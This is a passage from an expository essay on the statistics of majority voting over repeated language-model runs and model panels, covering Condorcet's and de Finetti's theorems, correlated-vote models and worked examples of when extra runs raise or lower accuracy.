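De Finetti's theorem is useful because it assumes nothing about how language models work. It does require the runs to be interchangeable, so it no longer applies if the company updates the model halfway through the batch. The operator must also be able to keep producing runs of the same kind indefinitely. Suppose an operator instead made runs in pairs, told one run in each pair to contradict the other on a yes-or-no question, and shuffled the two answers. The two answers would be exchangeable, and exactly one would always be right. Picking a coin at random from any collection and flipping it twice could not guarantee that result.

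There is some direct evidence that ordinary runs fit the coin model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied batches of runs whose most common answer was wrong. In five models with public weights, independent draws from a fixed set of preferences for each question reproduced nearly all the agreement. Some agreement remained unexplained in GPT-4.1 data, which came from a different sampling procedure. The questions were from science and mathematics, but extending the result to value questions is a small inference, since sampling works the same way for any question.

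The coin model also shows how strongly the runs are correlated. Two runs on question q are both right with probability p_q², so for a question drawn at random the chance is the average of p_q² over the class. If the runs were independent, it would be p². The difference between the two is the variance of p_q, and Peleg and Zamir derive the same result for exchangeable votes in general. Dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, gives the *pairwise correlation*:

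ρ = Var(p_q) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation ρ ranges from 0, when two runs are unrelated, to 1, when they are always right or wrong together. It can be 0 only if the model's competence p_q is the same on every question q in the class. Otherwise the runs are positively correlated, however carefully the operator isolates them. If the operator switches off random sampling, the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so every p_q is 0 or 1 and ρ is 1.

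### Where the majority settles

On any one question, Condorcet's result holds with p_q in place of p. As the operator adds runs, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if p_q is above 1/2 and almost certain to be wrong if it is below, in which case the question is *misleading* for this model. At exactly 1/2 it remains a coin toss. Averaging over the class gives

limit of majority accuracy = P(p_q > 1/2) + ½ P(p_q = 1/2).

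As runs are added, the majority on a yes-or-no question therefore settles on the model's modal answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With more than two options, the plurality does the same. Leaving ties aside, its accuracy tends to the share of questions on which the modal answer is correct. Peleg and Zamir prove that a majority of exchangeable voters becomes certain to be correct in the limit only if competence exceeds 1/2 with probability 1. A model meets this condition only if it is right more than half the time on every question in the class, except those with zero probability of coming up.

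Two invented classes of questions show how much this can matter. Suppose both contain yes-or-no questions about how members of Anna's pension fund would want their savings invested if they had studied the subject. In class (a), p_q is 0.8 on 70 percent of the questions and 0.2 on the other 30 percent. A single run is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Writing M(n, p) for Condorcet's chance of a correct majority, the majority of n runs is right with probability

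0.7 × M(n, 0.8) + 0.3 × M(n, 0.2) = 0.3 + 0.4 × M(n, 0.8),

because M(n, 0.2) = 1 − M(n, 0.8). With 11 runs, M(n, 0.8) is about 0.988 and the majority is right 69.5 percent of the time. M can never exceed 1, so no number of runs can take the majority above 70 percent. If the votes had been independent, each with a 0.62 chance of being right, 101 of them would have reached 99 percent.

The correlation in class (a) is substantial. The average of p_q² is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.46, and subtracting 0.62² leaves a variance of 0.0756. Dividing by 0.62 × 0.38 gives ρ = 0.32. In a very large batch, about 80 percent of the runs would give one answer and 20 percent the other, whether the question was one the model usually gets right or one it usually gets wrong. The share of correct runs on a single question would therefore be close to 80 or 20 percent, and 62 percent is the average across all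 the questions.

In class (b), p_q is 0.9 on 45 percent of the questions and 0.4 on the other 55 percent. A single run is right 62.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than in class (a). But the model's most common answer is wrong on 55 percent of the questions, so the majority's accuracy falls to 45 percent as the number of runs grows.

| Number of runs | Class (a) | Class (b) | Independent votes, p = 0.62 |
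|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 63.1% | 67.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 58.5% | 79.6% |
| 101 | 70.0% | 46.1% | 99.3% |
| No limit | 70.0% | 45.0% | 100% |

Comparing a single run with an unlimited majority on each kind of question shows why the classes differ. Where p_q is above 1/2, the majority raises the chance of success from p_q to 1, a gain of 1 − p_q. Where p_q is below 1/2, it lowers that chance to 0, a loss of p_q. In class (a) the gain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so voting adds 8 percentage points. In class (b) the gain is only 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, because a single run rarely fails on those questions, and the loss is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22.

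Voting reduces accuracy most on questions that are only slightly misleading. If p_q is 0.05, a single run is almost always wrong, so a majority vote can't do much worse. If p_q is 0.45, a single run is right almost half the time, but a large majority vote is almost always wrong. The loss grows slowly as runs are added, because a small lean toward the wrong answer reliably decides the vote only when there are many runs. This is why three runs in class (b) do slightly better than one, and an operator who tested batches of three and found an improvement could easily conclude that 101 would be better still.

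Dietrich and Spiekermann give a starker example. Their voters are right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A single voter is right 74 percent of the time, and a small group about 75 percent. As the group grows, its accuracy falls towards 50 percent, so the government would do better to ask one economist than a very large panel.

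The operator could not have seen the problem with class (b) from the correlation alone. In class (b), ρ is about 0.26, lower than in class (a), and a single run is slightly more accurate. The accuracy of a large vote depends on how much of the distribution of p_q lies on each side of 1/2, and neither the average nor the correlation determines that.

### Independence or competence, but rarely both

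Someone might still argue that Condorcet's theorem applies to runs. The model is usually right about questions of this kind, so the runs are competent. Once the question and prompt are fixed, nothing else could make one run's result depend on another's, so the runs are independent. By this argument, a large majority is almost certainly right.

Dietrich analyses an argument of this form about judges in a criminal court. Its claims of competence and independence are each sound on their own, but they use different probabilities. The competence claim is about a case drawn at random from all the cases the judges might hear, while the independence claim is about one particular case, with its evidence and circumstances fixed. A judge who is right in most trials may have little chance of being right when an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer.

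The operator can therefore fix the facts or leave them open, but either choice creates a problem for applying the theorem. If the operator fixes all the common causes, the runs are independent, but the model then has to be competent on Anna's question and on every other question to which the operator wants to apply the theorem. It is implausible that no question misleads the model. If the operator leaves the question open and considers the whole class, it is plausible that the model is right more often than wrong, but the runs are correlated. In class (a), fixing the question gives ρ = 0 and a p_q that may be 0.2, while leaving it open gives p = 0.62 and ρ = 0.32.

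Holding only some of the facts fixed does not help much. Suppose the operator considers only questions about arms shares, and p_q is 0.8 on 60 percent of these and 0.2 on the rest. The runs are still correlated, and their average competence within the topic is only 0.56. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It notes that the two premises are logically compatible. Both could hold for very easy questions, such as whether people would want a stranger to steal their savings, but a vote on those is unnecessary.

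The operator also cannot tell from the vote whether Anna's question is misleading, because the same split can come from high or low competence, as Goodin pointed out about elections. Dietrich suggests that deciding whether a problem is misleading may even be harder than solving it.

He is more confident about competence over a whole class of questions, at least when the class is a natural one and not, say, a collection of trick questions. One of his reasons is that a person who noticed being wrong more often than right could reverse every judgment. A weather forecaster can do this because she soon finds out whether it rained. The argument is less reassuring for value extrapolation, because Anna may never do the three months of study and nobody may ever learn what she would have concluded. A model could be wrong about a whole class of value questions for years without its operators having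 a reason to reverse its answers.

### When adding runs helps

Dietrich and Spiekermann resolve the tension by asking for less. They fix the problem, including all the common causes, so that votes are independent given the problem. They then allow competence to fall below 1/2 on some problems, provided that it tends to exceed 1/2. For runs of a model, this *tendency to competence* means that for every distance ε, p_q is at least as likely to be 1/2 + ε as it is to be 1/2 − ε. A p_q of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, a p_q of 0.8 at least as common as 0.2, and so on. (Where p_q varies continuously, the same condition applies to its density.)

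Under these premises they prove that the majority's accuracy never falls as the number of voters grows through odd values, and that it converges to P(p_q > 1/2) + ½ P(p_q = 1/2). Large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible if any problems are misleading or neutral.

The proof pairs each level of competence with its mirror image. For any x above 1/2, M(n, x) and M(n, 1 − x) add up to 1. If equally many questions have p_q = x and p_q = 1 − x, the majority is right on exactly half of them, whatever the number of runs. Only the surplus on one side can make the total change. Collecting these terms gives

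majority accuracy = Σ M(n, x) × [P(p_q = x) − P(p_q = 1 − x)] + P(p_q < 1/2) + ½ P(p_q = 1/2), over all x above 1/2.

Tendency to competence ensures that none of the differences in square brackets is negative. M(n, x) rises with n when x is above 1/2, so the sum never falls as n grows.

Class (a) meets the condition because p_q is 0.8 with probability 0.7 and its mirror image, 0.2, with probability 0.3. The difference between these probabilities is 0.4, which again gives the formula 0.3 + 0.4 × M(n, 0.8).

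Class (b) does not meet this condition. A p_q of 0.9 has probability 0.45 and its mirror image, 0.1, never occurs, which the condition allows. But a p_q of 0.4 has probability 0.55, while 0.6 never occurs. The accuracy of the majority is 0.55 + 0.45 × M(n, 0.9) − 0.55 × M(n, 0.6). As n grows, M(n, 0.9) soon gets close to 1 and can rise little further, while M(n, 0.6) keeps rising towards 1 and lowers the total. At three runs the majority is still slightly more accurate than a single run.

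Dietrich and Spiekermann expect the condition to hold for most realistic distributions. They regard their own counterexample as artificial, because competence takes only two values in it and these do not lie symmetrically around 1/2. The condition fits the thought that a good language model finds more questions easy than difficult, but it is stricter, because it has to hold at every distance from 1/2. A model might be nearly always right on simple value questions and lean slightly towards the wrong answer on many hard ones, perhaps because its training favoured cautious replies. It could then find more questions easy than difficult over the whole class and still have more questions at a competence of 0.45 than at 0.55. If its competence on the easy questions were already close to 1, adding runs would lower the majority's accuracy.

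Checking the condition would require testing volunteers, which is possible only for short processes of reflection. Researchers would have to run the model many times on each volunteer to estimate p_q for each question. An average score would not be enough to distinguish classes (a) and (b), because it is nearly the same for both.

The condition can hold even when a model's answers don't depend on the question. The model in the earlier example answers "no" with probability 0.6 to every question. If "no" is correct for 70 percent of the questions, p_q is 0.6 on those and 0.4 on the others, which meets the condition. One run is right 54 percent of the time, and the accuracy of the majority rises towards 70 percent as runs are added, because the majority says "no" more and more consistently. The theorem correctly predicts this improvement over the class of questions, but an operator who wanted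 to know about Anna would learn nothing from the vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education matters in a democracy. Under Condorcet's premises, a large enough electorate needs hardly any competence, but in their version of the theorem the share of easy problems sets a ceiling on the group's accuracy. Similarly, an operator can't raise the ceiling by adding runs, but can raise it by changing what each run knows or how well it reasons. In class (a), suppose that better descriptions of the fund's members raised p_q from 0.2 to 0.6 on a third of the misleading questions. The ceiling would then rise from 70 to 80 percent.

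They make a similar point about deliberation. Voters who discuss a problem share more common causes, so writers who relied on Condorcet's version worried that discussion would destroy independence. In the new version, the discussion is part of the problem being held fixed, and the question is whether discussion makes difficult problems easier. The same question would arise for runs that read and criticised one another's arguments before voting, although they may have less to teach one another than people do, because they start with the same weights.

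### Why more samples are not more evidence

A huge majority might be close to infallible in one setting, where each voter has independent evidence. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, distinguish two kinds of jury. In the first, each juror has a separate item of evidence about the crime, the items are independent given whether the defendant is guilty, and the number of jurors and items can grow without limit. Condorcet's theorem then applies, because each new juror brings new information about the defendant. In the second, all the jurors see the same evidence, and adding jurors adds only further interpretations of it.

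Dietrich and List model the second kind of jury by assuming that the truth produces the evidence and the evidence produces the votes. The ideal interpretation of a body of evidence is the verdict a perfect reasoner would reach from it. Each juror reaches that verdict with a probability above 1/2, which may be higher for clear evidence than for ambiguous evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the perfect reasoner. But the perfect reasoner can be wrong when the evidence is misleading. In their example, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime, and nobody can think of an innocent explanation for it. The jury's accuracy therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that.

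Runs of one model resemble this jury. Suppose that descriptions like Anna's point to the right answer 85 percent of the time, and that each run draws the ideal conclusion from a description with probability 0.6. One run is right with probability 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.57. A majority of 101 runs is right about 84 percent of the time, and this approaches 85 percent as the number of runs grows. Voting removes nearly all the errors that come from random sampling, but not those that come from the description.

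The comparison with a jury probably makes the runs look more reliable than they are, though. Dietrich and List assume that jurors are more likely than not to interpret any body of evidence correctly. But a model may systematically misread certain kinds of description, for instance by taking a religious background as a sign that someone will not change her mind. Most of its runs on those descriptions will then depart from the ideal interpretation, and the limit could be lower than 85 percent.

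Their model assumes that once the evidence is fixed, the truth makes no further difference to the distribution of the votes, so extra samples cannot make up for missing evidence. The same is true of runs, because given the weights and the prompt, only random numbers determine which words the language model writes, and those numbers have no connection with Anna. Even a million runs could not help the operator tell Anna apart from a woman who has the same description and would reach the opposite conclusion.

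Condorcet's result could apply again if the operator could keep producing new evidence about the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each perform a separate test for a virus on one patient. It adds that even these tests may not be fully independent, because something in the patient's body might make all of them unreliable. For Anna, the nearest equivalent would be to give each run the transcript of a different interview with her. That would add information at first. But if she is embarrassed about the money and plays down how much she cares about it, she will probably do so in every interview, and the majority will converge on values that understate how much it matters to her.

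## Models of correlated votes

The accuracy of a large vote among one model's runs over a class of questions depends on how often p_q is above 1/2, and an operator rarely knows how p_q varies. The average accuracy of the votes and the correlation between them are easier to estimate. Since the 1980s, economists, statisticians and political theorists have worked out how reliable a majority is when little more than these two quantities is known.

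Most models of correlated votes were designed for citizens who listen to the same commentators or argue with one another. These models fit some AI votes better than others. An AI vote may come from separate runs of one AI model, from runs that read one another's work before voting, or from a panel of several different AI models.

### The effective number of votes

Let X_i be 1 if vote i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each X_i has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, every pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of right votes is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² gives the variance of S, the share of votes that are right:

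Var(S) = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the votes are independent, this variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive and constant, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this lower bound to explain why adding AI agents does not guarantee a more reliable majority. For separate runs of one model, the remaining variance is the variance of p_q.

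The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of votes*:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on combining unreliable problem solvers, gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote share varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. In class (a) from the earlier example, where ρ is 0.32, 11 runs count as 2.6 independent votes and 101 runs as 3.05, and the limit is 3.12.

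*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, calls n_eff Kish's effective sample size and treats it as the number of independent votes in a panel. This description is easy to misread because the derivation of n_eff matches only the spread of the vote share, and two panels whose vote shares have the same average and spread can have very different chances of a correct majority.

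The gap shows up when one tries to turn n_eff into an accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this by treating the number of right votes as normally distributed:

chance of a correct majority ≈ Φ((p − 1/2) / √(p(1 − p) / n_eff)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies the formula to an unlimited number of runs in class (a), in class (b) from the same earlier example, and in a new class (c).

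| Class | One run | ρ | Ceiling on n_eff | Accuracy by the formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) p_q = 0.8 on 70%, 0.2 on 30% | 62% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 67% | 70% |
| (b) p_q = 0.9 on 45%, 0.4 on 55% | 62.5% | 0.26 | 3.8 | 69% | 45% |
| (c) p_q = 0.9 on 50%, 0.6 on 50% | 75% | 0.12 | 8.3 | 95% | 100% |

The formula comes close for class (a), though mostly by coincidence. It is badly wrong for class (b), because the share of right runs clusters around 0.9 and 0.4, while the normal curve has a single peak between them. It is too pessimistic for class (c). Some questions there are harder than others, which makes the runs correlated, but the model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a large enough vote is always right. This kind of correlation increases the number of runs needed to reach a given accuracy but does not cap accuracy. The ceiling of 1/ρ limits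 only how sharply the vote share can concentrate.

### Opinion leaders

The opinion-leader model, one of the oldest explanations of why votes are correlated, goes back to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. The leader does not vote, but every voter hears the leader's opinion. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is independent of everyone else's. In the original version, the leader is right with the same probability p as the voters.

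In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) converts π, the chance that a voter copies the leader, into a correlation ρ between votes. A voter is right with chance p + π(1 − p) if the leader is right and (1 − π)p if the leader is wrong, so the overall chance is still p. Two votes are linked only when both voters copy the leader, which happens with chance π², so their covariance is π²p(1 − p) and ρ = π².

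The limit follows from the same two chances. When the leader is right, voters are right more often than p, so a large majority is right as well. When the leader is wrong, a large majority can still be right if (1 − π)p is above 1/2, that is, if π is below 1 − 1/(2p). With p = 0.6, if voters copy the leader more than one time in six, a large majority repeats the leader's opinion and is right 60 percent of the time, like a single voter. The correlation at that point is 1/36, or about 0.028, so a correlation that would be hard to detect in a modest sample can remove all the gain from voting.

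Karge also reports a version for any number of options, in which voters may differ in competence and may approve more than one option. Let Δ be a margin by which the voters' own judgments favor the correct option over every other, on average. The limit still holds if π is below Δ / (1 + Δ), which for two options is the threshold above. The guarantee is weak for groups of ordinary size. With 100 voters, five options, Δ = 0.3, and a leader who is right half the time and whom voters copy 10 percent of the time, the guaranteed probability that the correct option wins is only 0.48, although the actual probability may be higher. With 1,000 voters, the guaranteed probability is above 0.999.

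According to Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, David Estlund showed in 1994 that leaders make a majority more reliable under certain conditions. Suppose each voter is right 55 percent of the time when deciding alone, but half the time copies a leader who is right 90 percent of the time. A majority of eleven such voters is right 89 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent if they all ignored the leader. Adding more voters raises the majority's accuracy only to about 90 percent, but independent voters would need more than 150 votes to reach that level.

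Classes (a) and (b) can both be described in this way. Class (a) would result if every run copied a leader with probability 0.6 and otherwise tossed a fair coin, and the leader were right on 70 percent of questions. Class (b) would result if every run copied a leader half the time and were otherwise right 80 percent of the time, and the leader were right on only 45 percent of questions. Copying the leader makes the runs more accurate in (a) and less accurate in (b), but the correlations are nearly the same.

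The model fits runs that all read one opinion before they answer. If the prompt for Anna's extrapolation quotes an adviser who thinks she would want to sell the arms shares, the adviser is the leader, and whether quoting him helps depends on how good his advice is. For separate runs without such a prompt, the leader can represent the common causes that shape every run. This is crude, because the model allows the runs only two levels of competence, one for questions the leader gets right and one for the rest.

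### Answers that spread from run to run

Influence can also build up as the vote proceeds. Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, modelled voting as draws from an urn, and Krishna Ladha studied the same processes in 1995. For example, the urn might start with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back together with another ball of the same kind. The first voter has a 3/5 chance of being right. The second has a 4/6 chance if the first was right and a 3/6 chance otherwise. Early votes therefore strongly influence later ones, and the group can get stuck on the wrong answer.

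In this urn, the correlation between any two votes is 1/6, and the number of right votes follows a beta-binomial distribution. The majority in a group of 11 is right 66 percent of the time, and this figure approaches 69 percent as the group grows. Pivato reports that, in general, Condorcet's limit fails for urns of this type, called Pólya urns, although a group remains more reliable than an individual.

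The limit of 69 percent comes from de Finetti's theorem. Drawing from this urn is equivalent to tossing a coin whose bias x has the beta density 12x²(1 − x), and the chance that x exceeds 1/2 is 11/16, or about 69 percent. Runs that read and imitate one another can therefore produce the same tallies, question after question, as runs that never communicate but are less accurate on some questions than on others. An auditor of AI votes cannot tell from the tallies alone which of the two happened.

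The beta-binomial can therefore describe separate runs as well as runs that see all earlier answers. But it is a convenient choice, and quite an optimistic one. Any beta distribution with an average above 1/2 meets Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition of tendency to competence, so adding runs can never lower the majority's accuracy. An operator who fits a beta-binomial to test results has therefore ruled out class (b) before looking at the data. When runs do read one another, a language model may not follow earlier answers in the proportion that the urn prescribes.

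Berg and Ladha also considered urns from which voters draw balls without replacing them. Each right vote then leaves fewer right balls for the others, so the votes are negatively correlated, and Condorcet's limit holds. Pivato remarks that no amount of negative correlation is too much for finding the truth. But when many votes are equally correlated, ρ can be only slightly negative. Because a variance is never negative, the variance formula implies that n such votes have a ρ of at least −1/(n − 1), which is −0.01 for 101 votes. Separate runs of one model have no way to produce even that much negative correlation.

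### How much correlation a majority can survive

Other researchers did not model the source of the correlation at all. They asked how much of it a majority can tolerate. Ladha proved in 1992 that both halves of Condorcet's theorem survive if the average correlation between voters is low enough. One can see how such a bound arises from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far below its mean. If the share of right votes has mean p and variance V, the chance that it is 1/2 or less is at most

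V / (V + (p − 1/2)²).

The majority beats a single voter whenever this is below 1 − p. Putting V = p(1 − p) / n_eff and simplifying gives the condition

n_eff > (p / (p − 1/2))².

Voters who are right 60 percent of the time need more than 36 effective votes, and voters who are right 80 percent of the time need about seven. Since n_eff stays below 1/ρ, a large vote meets the condition only if ρ is below ((p − 1/2) / p)², which is 0.028 for p = 0.6 and 0.14 for p = 0.8. The opinion-leader model has the same thresholds, and when ρ is just above them, a large majority in that model does no better than one voter. The accuracy and correlation of the votes alone therefore cannot support a more generous guarantee.

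Above the threshold, a large vote may be better or worse than one run. Classes (a) and (b) both far exceed the threshold, which is about 0.04 for p near 0.62. A large vote is still better than one run in (a), but much worse in (b).

Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, looked for conditions that a group must meet for its majority to become certain of being right as the group grows. They prove that average competence must be at least 1/2 + D/2, where D is the average distance between the share of right votes and its mean in a very large group. Deviations above and below the mean balance, so the average shortfall is D/2. If this is more than the amount by which average competence exceeds 1/2, the share must sometimes drop below one half, and the majority is then wrong.

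In class (a), D is 0.252, so the test requires an average competence of at least 0.626. The voters average 0.62 and fail, and the test correctly shows that no number of runs can make the majority certain to be right. In class (b), D is 0.2475 and the required average is 0.624. The voters there average 0.625 and pass, but their majority is right only 45 percent of the time, so passing the test is no evidence that voting works.

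Peleg and Zamir also show that a majority vote can be reliable despite lasting correlation. If infallible voters join any group of correlated voters and form a bare majority at every group size, the vote is always right, although the other voters remain as correlated as before. Operators have no infallible voters to add, but the example shows that shared errors do harm only when the voters who share them can outvote everyone else.

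The broadest result of this kind is Pivato's. It covers every rule whose outcome depends only on the average of the votes, once one has written each vote as a number or a list of numbers. Majority and plurality rule belong to this family, and so do taking the median or the mean of numerical estimates and several ways of combining rankings. Such a rule converges on the truth under three conditions:

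- Each voter's average vote, over the random influences on it, points to the correct answer.
- The variance of individual votes does not grow as fast as the number of voters.
- The average covariance between different voters shrinks to zero as the group grows.

Votes for one of a few fixed options always meet the condition on variance. Separate runs of one model cannot meet both the conditions on covariance and on the average vote unless the class has no misleading questions. This is Dietrich's conflict between independence and competence. Over a whole class, the covariance between two runs stays the same however many runs there are. On Anna's question alone, the covariance is zero, but if that question is misleading, the average vote favors the wrong answer.

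Pivato's theorem is more favorable to letting runs read one another. He considers voters who are correlated only with their neighbors in a social network, and proves that the average covariance vanishes as long as the average number of neighbors grows more slowly than the population, even if a few people have an enormous number of neighbors. If each run reads the drafts of five others, the number of neighbors stays the same however many runs there are, so the reading adds no lasting obstacle beyond the weights and prompt that the runs share anyway. The theorem no longer applies if each run reads a tenth of the others, because the number of neighbors then grows in proportion to the total. He reaches a similar conclusion about deliberation in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of people they trust, provided nobody is too influential.

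With a panel of K models, each run equally often, the average covariance approaches (W + (K − 1)B) / K as the number of runs increases. Here W is the average covariance between runs of the same model, and B is the average between runs of different models. Adding runs therefore does not bring the average covariance to zero. Adding models would bring it toward zero, but only if their errors were unrelated to those of the models already on the panel, so that B was zero.

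### A common factor behind several models

In practice, different models do tend to fail on the same questions. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe this with a Gaussian common factor, a device that banks have used to model loans that default together. Each model j has a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ_j.

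Each model's hidden score combines U, a normally distributed factor that all the models share, with ξ_j, a separate normal variable for each model. U can be interpreted as how easy the question is, and r is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a cutoff τ. Setting τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, makes each model right with probability α.

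For a given U, the errors are independent, and in a very large panel the share of wrong votes settles at Φ((τ − √r × U) / √(1 − r)). This is above one half exactly when U is below τ/√r. Since U is a standard normal variable, an unlimited panel is wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r).

If each model is right 80 percent of the time and r = 0.5, the majority vote of an unlimited panel is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.2)/0.71) = Φ(−0.84/0.71) ≈ 0.12, so it is right about 88 percent of the time. It is right more than 99 percent of the time at r = 0.1 and 81 percent at r = 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes would do better under these assumptions.

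The hidden correlation r differs from ρ, the pairwise correlation in whether runs answer correctly, and confusing the two would lead to large errors. At an accuracy of 0.8, r = 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.29.

The researchers tested the model on 12 language models and 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from a set of medical exam questions. They estimated a hidden correlation for every pair of language models and used the estimates to simulate errors. The simulation reproduced how often each pair failed together, but only because they had fitted it to those figures. It also came close to the real distribution of the number of language models that were wrong on the same question. This is a more serious test, although they fitted and checked the model on the same data. It is unknown whether the model would describe language models' errors about what people would value on reflection. Medical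 exams have answer keys, and a shared misconception about Anna might not produce the same pattern of errors as a hard anatomy question.

This model is also optimistic, because √r is less than 1 and so an unlimited panel always does better than a single member if members are right more than half the time. Like the beta-binomial, it cannot represent a class such as (b), where the majority of a large panel is right less often than a single member.

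### Why accuracy and correlation do not settle the matter

The models give different results for the same votes because accuracy and pairwise correlation are compatible with more than one pattern of errors. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski 2008) shows how much they leave undetermined. Three voters can produce eight patterns of right and wrong votes. The probabilities of those patterns must add up to 1, give each voter the stated accuracy, and give each of the three pairs the stated correlation. That makes seven equations for eight unknowns, and the gap grows quickly with more voters. The table shows different ways in which three voters can each be right 75 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. The top row shows independent voters for comparison.

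| Pattern of votes | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 42% | 42% | 14% | 2% | 84% |
| Lowest possible accuracy | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Only pairs correlated | 51% | 28% | 17% | 4% | 79% |
| Closest to independence | 48% | 37% | 8% | 7% | 84% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 45% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

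The majority is least accurate when errors always come in pairs, since two wrong votes are just enough to lose. It is most accurate when each voter errs either alone or together with both of the others, since a unanimous error uses three wrong votes when two would be enough. The majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, and the top of that range is higher than for a majority of independent voters.

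"Only pairs correlated" refers to a formula by the statistician R. R. Bahadur. It starts from the probability that a pattern would have if the votes were independent and multiplies it by a correction for the correlations within pairs, within groups of three, and so on. Kaniovski keeps the pairs and sets the rest to zero. The majority's accuracy is then

M(n, p) − ρ × n(n − 1) × (p − 1/2) × C(n − 2, (n − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2),

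where M(n, p) is Condorcet's figure for independent votes. Here positive correlation always hurts a competent group, and enlarging the group can hurt too. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2, a majority of three is right 62 percent of the time, a majority of seven 59 percent, and a majority of eleven 53 percent, which is worse than one voter. Kaniovski shows that enlargement becomes useful again beyond a certain size. The recovery can be very small: with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.15, accuracy slips from 75.8 percent with five voters to 75.2 percent with eleven, and two more voters raise it by about 0.02 points.

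The formula gives negative probabilities unless ρ is at most 2/(n − 1), so it cannot describe large groups. At the correlation in class (a), this limits it to seven votes, but runs of one model can keep the same correlation through any number of votes. The formula is better suited to small panels of different models, where one can estimate the correlation of each pair but has too little data to estimate anything more complicated.

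The distribution "closest to independence" is the one with the required accuracy and correlation that has the smallest sum of squared differences from the distribution of independent votes. Kaniovski proves that, for equally competent voters under simple majority rule, the majority is then exactly as accurate as if the votes were independent, whatever the correlation. Positive correlation makes it more likely that everyone is right and that everyone is wrong, and the effects cancel. For 101 votes with p = 0.6, such a distribution exists only for correlations up to about 0.001. Even so, the result shows that a higher correlation need not make the majority less reliable, contrary to a common assumption.

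Average accuracy and correlation do not determine how accurate a large vote is, even among runs of one model, whose votes have the simple structure of de Finetti's theorem. Suppose that runs are right 80 percent of the time and that ρ is 0.29, which gives a ceiling of 3.4 effective votes. The Gaussian and beta models both put the accuracy of an unlimited vote at about 88 percent, while the original opinion-leader model puts it at 80 percent, the same as one run. If p_q is 0.55 on 43 percent of the questions and 0.99 on the others, the accuracy is 100 percent. If p_q is just below 0.5 on 34 percent of the questions and 0.96 on the others, it is 66 percent.

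The models differ in their share of misleading questions. The Gaussian and beta models agree closely, but this is not reassuring, because both assume a tendency to competence.

| Model or condition | Assumption about dependence | Accuracy of an unlimited vote | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion leader | Each vote copies one leader with chance π | 100% if π is below a threshold, otherwise the leader's accuracy | Runs that all read the same opinion |
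| Low average correlation | ρ is below ((p − 1/2) / p)² | Higher than that of one voter | Panels whose errors are almost unrelated |
| Pólya urn (beta-binomial) | Each vote makes later votes more likely to match it | The chance that a beta-distributed competence exceeds 1/2 | Runs that read all earlier answers; separate runs, if p_q follows a beta curve |
| Bahadur formula, pairs only | No correlation beyond pairs, and ρ at most 2/(n − 1) | None, because the group cannot grow while ρ stays fixed | Small panels of different models |
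| Vanishing average covariance | Most pairs of voters are nearly unrelated | 100% | Runs that each read a few others, on a question that does not mislead the model |
| Gaussian common factor | One normal factor shifts every vote | Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) / √r) | Large panels of different models |

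## Measured dependence among runs and among models

The reliability of a large vote depends on how many questions mislead the model, and the model's average accuracy and the correlation between its runs do not determine that number. Researchers can estimate it when they already know the answers. In 2025 and 2026, several did so with exam questions, by running one model many times or by comparing the mistakes of different models.

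### How to measure dependence

Suppose a researcher takes a few hundred questions with known answers and runs a model K times on each. If k_q of the runs on question q are right, then k_q / K estimates p_q, and the average of these shares, p̂, estimates the model's general competence. The correlation depends on how often two runs on the same question are both right. A question with k_q right runs has k_q(k_q − 1) / 2 such pairs out of K(K − 1) / 2, which leads to the estimate

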